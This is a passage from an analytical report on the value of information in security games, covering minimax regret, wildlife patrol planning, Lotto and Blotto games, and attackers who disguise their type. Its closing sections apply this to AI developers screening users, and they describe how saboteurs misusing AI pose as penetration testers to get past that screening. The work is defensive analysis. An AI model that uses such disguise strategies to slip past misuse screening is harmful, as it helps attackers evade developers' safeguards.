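An operator that doesn't know the adversary's type or strength has to decide which to investigate. Jackson and colleagues use the term "expected value of partial perfect information" for the value of learning one unknown while the others remain uncertain.

Suppose the adversary has either 80 or 100 impostors and is either malicious or an advertiser, with all four combinations equally likely. Without information, the best design is COMPLETE, which averages 229 points. An operator that learned only the number of impostors would build LINE against 80 and COMPLETE against 100, and average 251. An operator that learned only the intent would build SPARSE against a malicious adversary and COMPLETE against an advertiser, and average 250.5. Knowing the number of impostors is therefore worth 22 points, and knowing the intent is worth 21.5.

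Learning both is worth 31.5 points, well below the 43.5-point sum of their separate values, because the two pieces of information prevent some of the same mistakes. A defender that has already learned one should therefore recalculate the value of the other before deciding whether to learn it too.

### Choosing without a prior

The calculations so far require a value for *q*, and a defender may have no good grounds for choosing one, but a range may be enough. A defender that is sure *q* lies between 0.5 and 0.9 should build COMPLETE, since it is the better design throughout that range.

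The choice is harder if the range includes the break-even prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes two rules for a defender with a set of priors. The defender can maximize the lowest average payoff over the set or minimize the highest average regret. If *q* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, COMPLETE's lowest average payoff is 208.4, below SPARSE's, so the payoff rule selects SPARSE. But the highest average regret is 30 for SPARSE and 26.6 for COMPLETE, so the regret rule selects COMPLETE. If the set includes every possible prior, the payoff rule becomes maximin and the regret rule becomes minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.

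With 100 impostors, maximin selects SPARSE and minimax regret selects COMPLETE, because the 270 points that COMPLETE yields against an advertiser raise the regret of SPARSE but don't affect either design's lowest payoff. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which lead to the same choice only in special cases.

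Minimax regret can also favour a mixture. Manski considers a planner who doesn't know which of two medical treatments is better and can give each to part of the population. Maximin assigns everyone to the treatment with the better worst case, while minimax regret splits the population to limit both possible errors. Under Manski's formula, an operator facing 100 impostors builds COMPLETE with probability 50/88 (57%) and SPARSE otherwise. The average regret is then 21.6 points against either type.

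That 21.6 is also the highest possible value of perfect information, because minimax regret prepares the operator for the prior at which knowing the adversary's type is worth most. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, compute minimax-regret strategies by imagining a game against "nature", an opponent that picks the unknown facts to make the defender's regret as large as possible. In the network example, nature's best strategy is to make the adversary an advertiser 43% of the time, which is the break-even prior.

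Evidence about the adversary's type is also worth more under minimax regret than under maximin. An operator that acts on the 80% test averages 212.4 points against a malicious adversary, because it wrongly builds COMPLETE a fifth of the time. Always building SPARSE guarantees 220, so a maximin operator ignores the test. Even a perfect test would be worth nothing to that operator, since it cannot raise the guarantee above 220. Under minimax regret, the 80% test is valuable because acting on it limits the average regret to 10 points against an advertiser and 7.6 against a malicious adversary.

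*Learning Against Nature* (2026) finds a similar problem when a decision-maker doesn't know how informative the data are. In the worst case the data are worthless, so maximin leads the decision-maker to ignore them. A developer that reasons strictly by maximin will therefore see no point in verifying users, however well the verification works. Minimax regret, by contrast, penalizes ignoring data that could have been very informative.

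### Poachers in a Ugandan park

Wildlife protection researchers have applied minimax regret to data on real attackers. Rangers can patrol only part of a park at a time, and they don't know exactly what poachers stand to gain in each place because they have no exact count of the animals. In *Making the most of Our Regrets*, Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues developed an algorithm called ARROW, which takes a range for each unknown payoff and finds the patrol plan whose maximum regret is lowest. They chose minimax regret because it gives less conservative plans than maximin.

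An example with two places and one patrol illustrates this. A successful poacher gains between 2 and 3 in the first place and between 5 and 7 in the second. A poacher who is caught loses at most 2 in the first and 9 to 10 in the second. ARROW's plan covers the first place 35% of the time and the second 65%. Its regret is largest if the first place is as attractive to poachers as it could be and the second is as unattractive as it could be. The plan then yields −0.14, while a split of 48% and 52% would have yielded 2.06, so the regret is 2.20.

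Nguyen and colleagues used a year of ranger patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda to predict where poachers would strike. The records contained 40,611 observations and 2,352 poaching attacks in 2012. The researchers assigned the observations to 2,423 cells of one square kilometre. They fitted models of poacher behaviour to 80% of the attacks and tested them on the rest. The best model used patrols, animal density, the penalty for being caught and the distance from the park's entry points. It scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 without distance. A model of perfectly rational poachers predicted attacks extremely poorly, so rangers who planned for the cleverest possible attacker would have prepared for one they weren't facing.

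Nguyen and colleagues then compared ARROW with maximin in simulated parks, using 40 randomly generated sets of payoffs for each data point. The largest regret was significantly higher under both maximin and a version of ARROW that assumed perfectly rational poachers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ARROW is designed to minimize regret and maximin is designed for a different goal. In ten random samples of 50 cells from the Ugandan data, ARROW's plans had significantly lower largest regret than the rangers' past patrols, whether the uncertainty about animal density was small or large. This too was a calculation, so it doesn't show how many animals the plans would have saved in the field.

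ARROW can also help a defender without a prior decide what to investigate. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a drone that could survey three of 25 cells per flight, for five flights, and assumed that each survey would halve the uncertainty about a cell. Sending the drone to the cells that contributed most to the largest regret reduced that regret significantly more than choosing routes at random. A defender that trusts no prior can therefore use the reduction in the largest regret instead of the expected value of information.

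### Between the average and the worst case

A defender may trust its prior but still care more about bad outcomes than good ones. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, models players who evaluate uncertain payoffs in this way. The main example is entropic utility. If payoff *x<sub>i</sub>* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the utility is

−(1/θ) log(Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* e<sup>−θ*x<sub>i</sub>*</sup>),

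where θ measures aversion to risk. As θ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as θ grows it approaches the lowest payoff, as in maximin. In between, it is equivalent to letting an imaginary opponent shift probability towards bad outcomes, at a price that rises with the size of the shift.

The uncertainty in Sinha's work is about the environment, such as where the elephants are, but the formula works equally well for uncertainty about the adversary's type. In the example with 100 impostors, a risk-neutral operator builds COMPLETE if it is at least 43% sure of facing an advertiser. That threshold rises to 54% with θ = 0.01, 86% with θ = 0.05 and 98% with θ = 0.1, and a maximin operator would have to be certain. The choice of θ therefore determines how much evidence the operator requires before relaxing a defence.

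In Sinha's experiments, allowing for the players' attitudes to risk brought modest gains. The experiments used 1,592 satellite-collar readings from elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, grouped into ten places that two patrols could protect from simulated poachers. More risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more places, and the best defence concentrated on the places where elephants were most often found. Sinha calculated patrol plans from the earlier 70% of the readings and tested them on the rest. Plans that allowed for attitudes to risk did essentially no worse than plans that assumed risk-neutral players. They helped most when each patrol could cover only one place and the poachers were very risk-averse, and made almost no difference when patrols could cover several places. Sinha proves that computing even approximately optimal strategies is NP-hard, which means that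 no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

### The case for maximin

A prior needs some basis, and for rare attacks there may be none. The rangers in Uganda recorded 2,352 attacks in one year. Nguyen and colleagues contrast such settings with counter-terrorism, where earlier research on security games lacked large amounts of data about attackers. Manski has long criticized policy analysts for "incredible certitude", or exact predictions based on unsupported assumptions. A figure of 43% for the chance that an unknown adversary is harmless might well deserve the same criticism.

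Even good records of past attacks can be a poor guide to future ones, because attackers respond to the defence. In seven years of patrol data from the same Ugandan park, Xu and colleagues found that more patrolling in one place reduced later poaching there but increased it nearby, which suggests that some poachers had moved. Similarly, an operator might build COMPLETE because most past adversaries were advertisers. A malicious adversary can do more damage to that network than to SPARSE, so the choice may attract the type that the operator considered unlikely.

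These reasons to distrust priors don't favor maximin over minimax regret, which doesn't need a prior either. The reason to prefer maximin is that some losses cannot be recovered. Minimax regret treats 50 points of missed benefit as worse than 38 points of damage, which is reasonable only if the operator can survive the damage. Suppose the network collapses for good if welfare falls below 200, and the operator counts collapse as a payoff of zero. COMPLETE then has a regret of 220 against a malicious adversary, so minimax regret selects SPARSE, as maximin does. A risk-neutral operator would need to be 81% sure that the adversary is an advertiser before building COMPLETE. So if the defender can quantify the irrecoverable loss, it can be included in the payoffs used by the other rules. Maximin is most useful when the defender knows that one outcome is far worse than the rest but cannot say by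 how much.

Minimax regret also has a flaw that maximin avoids. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the operator discovers a fourth design that yields 240 against a malicious adversary and 200 against an advertiser. This raises the best possible payoff against a malicious adversary, so the largest regret of COMPLETE rises from 38 to 58. The largest regret is still 50 for SPARSE and is 70 for the new design. Minimax regret therefore switches from COMPLETE to SPARSE, even though it ranks the new design last. Maximin selects SPARSE with or without the new design.

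Manski points out that decision theory assumes the defender can list every possible state of the world, and gives no guidance on possibilities missing from the list. This limitation applies to maximin too. An operator that considered at most 100 impostors would build SPARSE, which is the wrong worst-case defence against 200.

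## Do other security models find the same pattern?

In Collins and Brown's network, knowing an adversary's intent helps by up to 22 points against moderately strong adversaries but does not help against weak or strong ones. This pattern could be an accident of using a single small model. Other security models also compare an informed side with an uninformed one, but what the uninformed side doesn't know varies. It may be the opponent's next move, the opponent's total strength, the value of the targets or the attacker's aims, and only the last of these is intent.

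### Scouts on a battlefield

In a Colonel Blotto game, two sides divide limited forces over several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. The General Lotto game is an easier version in which each side has to keep to its budget only on average, over many random draws. In the solution, the stronger side sends a random amount between zero and twice its average. The weaker side sometimes draws from the same range and otherwise sends nothing, so it wins half of the battlefields it contests. A defender with budget *B* facing an opponent with a larger budget *R* therefore wins a share *B*/(2*R*) of the total value. If the defender is the stronger side, it wins 1 − *R*/(2*B*).

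Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, added reconnaissance to this game, after the Dutch Ministry of Defence brought them the problem of a drone that sometimes spots enemy troops on their way to a field. With probability *u*, the defender sees how much the opponent has sent before responding. It then either matches that number exactly, which wins because it also wins ties, or sends nothing. Let *r* = *B*/*R* be the defender's relative strength. Its chance of winning a field is

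- *r*, if *r* ≤ *u*;
- (*u* + *r*)/2, if *u* ≤ *r* ≤ 1;
- 1 − (1 − *u*)²/(2(*r* − *u*)), if *r* ≥ 1.

The value of the information is the chance of winning with scouts minus the chance without them. It is *r*/2 when the defender is heavily outnumbered, *u*/2 when the defender is less outnumbered or equal in strength, and falls towards zero as the defender's advantage grows. The table shows the case in which scouts see half of the opponent's moves.

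| Defender's forces relative to opponent's | Chance of winning without scouts | Chance of winning with scouts | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 2 | 75% | 91.7% | 16.7 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 96.4% | 8.9 |
| 10 | 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 |

Matching a force that the scouts have seen takes as many troops, on average, as contesting a field blind, but it always wins instead of winning half the time. Each field the scouts reveal therefore adds half a win, until the defender runs out of troops to send. Beyond that point better scouting adds nothing. A much stronger defender also gains little from scouting, because it would have won most of the fields anyway.

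A small gain may still be the best one available. Brethouwer and colleagues compare a slight increase in *u* with an equal increase in *r*. Between *r* = *u* and equal forces, the two are worth the same. A defender that has twice the opponent's forces and already sees half the moves gains five times as much from better scouting as from more forces. On a fixed budget, a defender should therefore buy both information and forces if information is cheaper. If information is more expensive, the defender should buy only forces until the budget is large, and then give up some of them for information. This assumes that information has a constant price. Brethouwer and colleagues acknowledge that the last details usually cost more to obtain than the first, so their model probably overstates the value of heavy spending on scouts.

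### An opponent of unknown strength

Scouts reveal an opponent's move, but a defender may also be uncertain about the opponent's capability, meaning its overall strength. In *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) solved the Lotto game for an opponent whose budget is either high or low, when only the opponent knows which. They left to future work how much the defender would gain from learning the budget, but this can be calculated from their formulas. In the table, the defender's budget is 1, and the opponent's is equally likely to be a given amount or twice that amount.

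| Opponent's possible budgets | Value of learning which, as a share of everything at stake |
|---|---|
| 0.4 or 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.67 or 1.33 | 2.1% |
| 0.91 or 1.83 | 4.4% |
| 2 or 4 | 2.1% |
| 10 or 20 | 0.4% |

As long as the opponent is weaker than the defender, each extra unit of the opponent's budget adds the same amount to the defender's loss. Only the average budget then matters, and the defender already knows the average. Once the opponent is stronger, each further unit adds less than the one before, and the loss levels off as the budget grows. Not knowing the budget therefore hurts the defender only if the opponent might be stronger. Learning the budget can be worth more when the uncertainty is wider. For example, it is worth 7.8% if the budget is either 0.5 or 3.

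These numbers are small, partly because the defender's budget is fixed. Information matters more when a player must decide how much to invest. In *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*, Paarporn and Brown (2022) let a player with a secret budget send a signal about it before the other side raises its forces. Suppose the secret budget is 1.2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0.5, and the other side has a per-unit cost of 0.5. By their formulas, without a signal the other side raises 0.84 units and the secretive player wins 42% of the value. Now suppose the secretive player always announces a high budget when it has one, and 17% of the time when it doesn't. The announcement is then just credible enough that the other side raises nothing when it hears it, and the secretive player's average share rises to about 63%. In some cases signalling can nearly double that share.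 Paarporn and Brown also found that slight changes in the other side's costs and prior beliefs can cause sharp jumps in how much it invests.

### Targets of unknown value

Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games*, made the value of the battlefields the unknown. In their main example, one of three battlefields is worth more than the others, and each is equally likely to be the valuable one. The weaker player knows which it is and the stronger player doesn't. Let γ be the weaker player's budget as a fraction of the stronger player's, and suppose that each minor battlefield is worth α times the major one. Payoffs run from −1, for losing everything, to 1. If neither player is informed, the weaker one gets γ − 1. Subtracting this from the equilibrium payoffs in the paper shows that information adds

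(1 − α)/(1 + 2α) × 2γ, if γ ≤ 1/3;

(1 − α)/(1 + 2α) × (2 − γ − 1/(3γ)), if 1/3 ≤ γ ≤ 1.

Whatever the value of α, the gain from information peaks at γ = 1/√3, or about 0.58, where the opponent has about 1.7 times the player's forces. If the minor battlefields are almost worthless, the gain is 0.85 at the peak and 0.67 when the two sides have equal forces, and it approaches zero as the informed player becomes very weak. With battlefields valued this way, an informed player with slightly more than a third of the opponent's forces can come out ahead.

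However, the peak depends on the unit used to measure the information's value. Paarporn and colleagues also calculate what share of its budget the weaker player could give up for the information without ending up worse off. When the minor battlefields are almost worthless, it could give up two thirds, whatever its strength, as long as it is no stronger than its opponent. By that measure, information is as valuable to a very weak player as to a moderately weak one.

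The same paper solves a Colonel Blotto game with two battlefields and strict budgets, where the value of information jumps from zero to its maximum once a player has more than half of the opponent's forces. Below half, the player loses both fields whatever it knows, because the opponent can outnumber it in both places at once. Just above half, if one field holds nearly all the value, knowing which one reduces the player's expected loss from 0.5 to almost nothing. A player with three quarters of the opponent's forces would lose only 0.25 without the information, so the information helps it less.

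### The price of uncertainty

The Lotto games have two opponents, but many defenders share a network with other people whose precautions also affect them. *The Price of Uncertainty in Security Games* (Grossklags, Johnson and Christin, 2009) models one expert among *N* users of a network. Each user has a random probability of being attacked and can pay for protection or for insurance, such as backups. The expert understands how everyone's choices interact, while the others consider only their own risk. With full information, the expert knows every user's probability of attack and can work out who will protect themselves. Otherwise, the expert knows only their own probability and how the others' are distributed. The uncertainty is therefore about other users' risk. Attackers make no choices in this model, so they have no intent to discover and no strength to vary.

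Grossklags and colleagues measured the cost of ignorance in three ways. The difference metric subtracts the uninformed expert's payoff from the informed expert's. The payoff-ratio metric divides one by the other. The cost-ratio metric also divides them, but sets the expert's initial wealth to zero so it compares only costs. Each metric uses the prices of protection and insurance at which ignorance costs the most, so the results are upper limits on that cost.

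The answer also depends on how the users' efforts combine. In the best-shot game, the network is as safe as its best-protected member. The difference metric is then

2*L*(*N* − 1)<sup>*N*−1</sup>/(*N* + 1)<sup>*N*+1</sup>,

where *L* is the loss from a successful attack. This grows in proportion to the loss but shrinks roughly with the square of the number of users. It is 7.4% of the loss with two users, 0.27% with ten and 0.04% with 25. With ten users, an investigation that costs $1,000 is worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeds about $368,000, even at the most favourable prices. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that only extremely large losses would justify paying a reasonable price to learn about the others.

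That conclusion fits the best-shot game. It also fits the total-effort game, in which safety depends on the average user, because the value of information also falls quickly there as the network grows. It fits the weakest-link game less well. In that game the least-protected user determines everyone's safety, and the difference metric stays roughly constant however many users join. The paper's general statement that information matters less in larger networks is therefore too broad, although the payoff ratio falls in all three games once there are more than four users. In all the cases, ignorance reduces the expert's payoff by at most 20% of the possible loss.

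The cost ratio suggests the opposite, but Grossklags and colleagues advise against using it, remarking that it would mainly be useful for marketing. Suppose there are two users in the best-shot game and protection costs 1% of the possible loss. The uninformed expert's expected cost is 0.5% of the loss, and the informed expert's is 0.01%. Information cuts the expected cost by 98%, but that saves less than half a percent of the possible loss.

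### Attackers with unknown aims

Garnaev, Baykal-Gursoy and Poor (2014), in *Incorporating Attack-Type Uncertainty Into Network Protection*, studied a problem closer to Collins and Brown's. Their attacker wants either to do as much damage as possible, for example by stealing card numbers, or to get in anywhere, perhaps to recruit machines for a later attack on somebody else. Concentrating on the most valuable nodes makes the others easier to enter, while covering every node protects the valuable ones less. They found that the attacker's payoffs jump at certain values of the probability of each type. A small change in the probability can greatly alter the best defence near such a value, but makes very little difference elsewhere.

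Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy, in *Cost-Efficient Network Protection Games Against Uncertain Types of Cyber-Attackers*, added the cost of defence and derived formulas for the best allocation. They illustrate these with five nodes, worth 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, which differ in how well defensive effort works. If defence is free, the formulas give these shares of effort, rounded to the nearest percent:

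| Probability that the attacker wants maximum damage | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 11% | 15% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 23% |
| 11% to 33% | 26% | 22% | 18% | 15% | 20% |
| 33% to 52% | 34% | 38% | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Above 52% | 38% | 46% | 16% | 0 | 0 |

Within each row, the probability has no effect. But a defender who estimates it at 51% should spend 18% of its effort on the two least valuable nodes, while one who estimates it at 53% should leave them undefended.

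A jump in the best defence doesn't mean that knowing the attacker's type will help. If the two types are equally likely, the expected damage in this example is 0.345. If the defender learns the type, and the attacker knows this, the damage rises slightly to 0.356. An infiltrator facing an unsure defender mostly attacks the cheap nodes, which then work like Collins and Brown's decoys. When both sides know that the attacker is an infiltrator, the defender makes all the nodes equally hard to enter, and the infiltrator attacks the expensive ones too. This result depends on both sides moving at the same time. If the defender commits first, with the same payoffs, knowing the type reduces the expected damage from 0.333 to 0.318.

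Attackers who want the same things can also differ in how much risk they will accept. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015) gives an example with one guard and two targets. An attacker who gets caught at either target loses 1. Success brings a gain of 1 at the first target and 2 at the second. If the guard spends 40% of the time at the first and 60% at the second, both offer the attacker the same average gain of 0.2. The usual convention is that the attacker breaks such a tie in the defender's favor, which here means choosing the second target. A cautious attacker prefers the first, where success is likelier. If a successful attack there costs the defender 100, the defender's average payoff is −59.6. Guarding only the first target would have limited the loss to 1.

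Qian and colleagues compute a robust plan, the one with the best worst case over every possible degree of attacker risk aversion, including none, instead of trying to measure how risk-averse the attacker is. In simulations with 50 targets, this plan did significantly better than maximin, which guards against attackers who would choose any target at all. Knowing roughly what kind of attacker to expect was therefore useful even without knowing the exact type. The advantage shrank as the two sides' interests became more opposed. Qian and colleagues prove that it disappears when the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, because the robust plan and maximin are then identical. Likewise, maximin causes large regret in Collins and Brown's model only against an advertiser.

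### Which parts of the pattern recur

The most dependable finding is that information is worth little against a much weaker opponent, which holds in both Lotto models that include such opponents. Another recurring pattern is that information is most valuable against opponents of middling strength, which in the examples above range from equal to the defender to about twice as strong.

Information also loses value against very strong opponents in the Lotto games, but gradually, and because an outnumbered defender lacks the forces to act on what it knows. In Collins and Brown's network, information loses its value because one of the three designs is best against both types when the adversary is very strong. This difference matters to a defender choosing what to buy. More forces would make information useful again in a Lotto game, but the network's operator gains nothing from identifying a strong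 adversary until a better design becomes available.

The sharp boundaries at 81 and 178 impostors come from the network model, where a component flips entirely or not at all. The two-battlefield Blotto game also has a sharp boundary, at half the opponent's forces, but the Lotto curves bend without jumping. Garnaev and colleagues found jumps as the probability of each type changes, not as the attacker gets stronger.

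The pattern may also fail to hold for the attacker's own information. In the ring networks that Paarporn and colleagues studied, when the better convention has an advantage of 0.5, an adversary that can influence fewer than half of the agents gains more from moving its impostors around than from knowing the network's structure. Knowing the structure helps more once the adversary can influence over half of the agents.

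The evidence is thinnest on intent. None of the Lotto games has an opponent with unknown aims. The models of Garnaev and colleagues and of Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy do have one, but they vary the probability of each type and the cost of defence, not the attacker's strength. Qian and colleagues vary the number of guards, but measure the benefit of a robust plan, not of learning who the attacker is. The claim that knowing an adversary's intent is most valuable at moderate strength therefore still rests on Collins and Brown's network.

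## What is the information worth if adversaries can disguise themselves?

A defender that tries to learn what an attacker wants gives the attacker a reason to lie. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies defenders who try out different defences, watch how the attacker responds and infer its preferences. Earlier algorithms assumed that the attacker always chooses the target it likes best. Gan and colleagues found that an attacker can often do better by responding as if it had other preferences. When the attacker lies optimally, the defender normally ends up playing its maximin strategy, which it could have computed without any information about the attacker.

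### Posing as the exact opponent

Their example has one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from A or 1 from B, and nothing if the guard is there. If the defender knows these payoffs, it guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker then gains 0.75 on average from either target. By the usual convention, the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor and attacks A, so the defender loses 0.25 on average.

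Now suppose the attacker responds throughout as if A were worth only 1 to it. The defender concludes that the two targets are equally attractive and splits the guard's time evenly. The attacker still attacks A, but it now gains 1.5 and the defender loses 0.5. An even split is the maximin strategy here, so the lie removes everything the defender stood to gain from learning.

The attacker in this example pretends that its gains are exactly the defender's losses. The same lie works in security games generally. The defender can always guarantee itself its maximin payoff, so whatever it believes about the attacker, it won't choose a strategy that it expects to give it less. The target it expects the attacker to choose must therefore have at least enough protection to secure that payoff. A maximin strategy can give every target just that much protection. The attacker can then choose the target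 it really prefers, at the lowest level of protection it could obtain by lying.

The result requires that the attacker prefer success to failure at every target and that the defender consider it possible that the attacker's interests are exactly opposed to its own. If maximin gives every target partial protection, every optimal lie leads the defender to maximin. Gan and colleagues also ignore what the attacker loses by lying while the defender is still learning, and they assume that the attacker keeps up the pretense afterwards. In games where the two sides' interests conflict less, other lies may benefit the attacker more. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) describes a follower who picks the outcome it likes best from all those it can trick the leader into learning.

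Assuming that the attacker keeps up the act limits the defender's losses more than it may seem to. Suppose the attacker pretends to value B at 3 and A at 1. The defender then guards B three quarters of the time. If the attacker drops the pretence and attacks A, the defender loses 0.75, which is worse than the 0.5 it would have lost with no information. Gan and colleagues exclude such switches because they would reveal the lie. That is reasonable if the attacker plans to attack again, but a saboteur may need to succeed only once.

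In Collins and Brown's network, a malicious adversary with 100 impostors gains by posing as an advertiser, because the operator then builds COMPLETE instead of SPARSE and loses 38 points. An advertiser has no reason to lie, because it wins 100 agents under either design. If the adversary gives up nothing by disguising itself, an operator that expects the disguise should ignore whatever the adversary reveals and act on its own prior, so the information is worth nothing. A saboteur misusing AI has the same incentive to pose as a penetration tester, who would gain nothing by posing as a saboteur.

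### A policy for using the reports

To counter such disguises, Gan and colleagues have the defender commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. In the example with two targets, the defender could announce that whenever an even split looks best, it will guard B only 49% of the time. An exact opponent would then prefer B, so an attacker posing as one must attack B to maintain the disguise. The attacker gains 0.51 by doing so, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

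A policy specifies a defence for every type the attacker might claim to be. For each type, Gan and colleagues divide the defender's payoff when that type lies as well as it can by the payoff if it were honest. The policy's score is the lowest of these ratios. The lowest payoff would be a poor score, because no policy can beat maximin against an attacker whose interests really are the exact opposite of the defender's. If the defender can list the possible types, an algorithm quickly finds the best policy, under which every type does best by telling the truth. If the types are unknown, Gan and colleagues propose a simpler policy that randomises which of several equally attractive targets the attacker has to attack, so that a liar cannot count on getting the one it wants.

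The researchers tested the policies in randomly generated games, most of them with 100 attacker types. When all the types were random, the policies were only marginally better than believing every report, because lying did little damage. When the researchers added an exact opponent to the list, believing every report hurt the defender much more. The defender then often did nearly as well under the best policy as with honest attackers, and the randomising policy usually fell between the best policy and believing every report. Much of the damage from lying therefore depended on whether attackers could plausibly claim to be the exact opponent.

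A defender may also have to learn from many attackers at once without knowing which of them is lying. *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, by Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, considers a defender who fits a single model to everybody's attacks while one clever attacker adds misleading attacks to the data. The defender works out what range of true behaviour could have produced the data after the cleverest manipulation, then plays maximin within that range, so manipulated data can still narrow the worst case. In simulations, a defender that ignored the deception did rapidly worse as the clever attacker's share of the attacks grew, while one that allowed for it declined far more slowly.

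### Holding back in the early rounds

An attacker may also hide its type by passing up good opportunities. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models a defender who starts with a prior over attacker types and updates it after each attack. An attacker that attacks a target other than its favourite loses something now but may find its favourite less protected later. The researchers computed equilibria for random games of two or three rounds and averaged each result over 220 games.

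Attackers lied most when the defender started out unsure, because a misleading attack could hardly change the defender's mind if the prior was close to 0 or 1. In the network with 100 impostors, knowing the type is also most valuable at a middling prior, so attackers may be most tempted to disguise themselves where information is most valuable. Attackers lied more often when there were more targets. They lied less often as the defender's resources approached the number of targets, because lying gains an attacker little when the defender can protect nearly everything.

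In games where both sides move at the same time, a defender that updated its beliefs as if attackers never lied suffered a significant loss, while one that expected lies lost much less. Nguyen and colleagues also examined a small game with two targets, two attacker types and one guard, in which the defender commits first. They proved that if the defender doesn't randomise between commitments, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies.

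Commitment can also make learning worthwhile against an opponent who plans ahead. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the result that a seller who sells repeatedly to the same patient buyer cannot earn more by learning what the buyer would pay, because the buyer will refuse good offers to keep later prices down. Albert and colleagues prove that pricing is an unusual case. In random games, under mild assumptions, the probability that learning helps approaches 1 as the number of possible types grows. Their proof uses a leader who promises to act on what it has learned only in the last round, so a follower who copies another type gives something up in every round but benefits only once.

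One of their examples is a security game with two targets and one guard, in which each of two equally likely attacker types values one target twice as much as the other. The defender gets 0.5 per round from the best fixed strategy. With the best policy over five rounds, it gets 0.588, about halfway to the 0.667 it could get from a fixed strategy if it knew the type. Some of this gain may come from commitment rather than learning, because the defender can promise to reward an attacker later for choosing a particular target now.

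The defender's loss depends on how much its opponent can act out of character. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) gives the follower (here, the opponent) a fixed budget for this over *T* rounds. If the budget is small, the total loss of the leader (the defender) grows only in proportion to log *T*, so the average loss per round approaches zero. If the budget grows in proportion to *T*, the total loss does too, and more rounds of learning don't reduce the average. A well-funded group can therefore stay in disguise for longer than a lone fraudster.

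An adversary's impatience helps the defender. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) considers followers who give less weight to later rounds, perhaps because they aren't sure they will take part in them. A misuse actor who expects to be banned any day likewise has less reason to spend months looking harmless.

### A spy among spammers

In Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio's *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*, the harmful type adapts to the test meant to identify it. An intruder in a computer network is either a spammer or a spy. The spammer mostly attacks the mail server but sometimes hits the file server at random. The spy wants the sensitive data on the file server. The defender counts hits on the file server and labels the intruder a spy if the count reaches a threshold.

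A fixed threshold usually fails. If the spy knows the threshold is four hits, it stops at three, so the defender should lower the threshold to three, and so on. In equilibrium the defender chooses the threshold at random, usually giving each possible threshold a probability equal to the spy's gain from one hit divided by its loss from being detected. One more hit then raises the spy's expected loss by as much as it gains. The spy copies the spammer's pattern of hits but leaves out the lowest hit counts.

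One of the paper's numerical examples has seven time slots. The spammer hits the file server in 10% of them, and one intruder in five is a spy. A spy loses 15 times as much from being detected as it gains from a hit. The defender uses each threshold from two to seven with probability 1/15, and the remaining 60% of the time it labels nobody a spy. By the paper's formulas, the defender catches only about 7% of spies and wrongly flags about 1% of spammers.

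The test is a weak detector, but it makes the spy attack less often. A spy with nothing to fear would hit the file server in all seven slots, while this one averages 2.1 hits. Most of the test's benefit comes from this restraint, so a defender that judged the test by the number of spies it caught would badly underrate it.

### When a signal separates types

The spy gives up hits to keep its disguise, and the attacker in the repeated games gives up targets. How much this helps the defender depends on how it compares with what an honest user gives up to look honest. If both types gain equally from passing a test, the test can separate them only if the harmful type has to give up more to pass. If the harmful type gains more, as a saboteur might from one working exploit, the difference in what they give up has to be larger. A test separates the types perfectly if honest users give up less than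 they gain by passing and harmful users give up more than they gain.

Suppose 990 penetration testers and 10 saboteurs ask a developer for the same help. Helping a tester gains the developer 1 point, and helping a saboteur loses 200. Helping everyone would lose a net 1,010 points, so without more information the developer should refuse them all, for a payoff of zero. The developer then introduces a test that 90% of the testers pass.

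| Share of saboteurs who pass | Payoff from helping everyone who passes | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 891 | 891 |
| 20% | 491 | 491 |
| 40% | 91 | 91 |
| 50% | −109 | 0 |
| 90% | −909 | 0 |

The test becomes worthless when about 45% of saboteurs pass, even though testers still pass twice as often. At that rate or higher, the developer should go back to refusing everyone. If helping a saboteur lost 2,000 points instead of 200, a single saboteur passing would make the test worthless.

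The number of saboteurs who pass the test depends on how much a disguise costs and how much access is worth to them. Suppose a convincing disguise would cost the ten saboteurs $2,000, $4,000 and so on up to $20,000, and access is worth $5,500 to each. Two will pay, and the test is worth 491 points. If somebody starts selling disguises at half the cost, five will pay and the test is worthless. The same happens if costs stay the same but a more capable model doubles the value of access to $11,000. A test that works for one model may therefore fail for its successor even if nobody has become better at cheating.

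### Claims, documents, certificates and account histories

A saboteur can type a tester's purpose into a prompt as easily as a tester can. Stated purposes may expose people who don't bother to lie, but only until they learn which purposes get answers. They are mainly useful because the user's later requests have to be consistent with them. Somebody who claims to be testing a shop's website, for example, invites suspicion by asking about the controls of a water utility.

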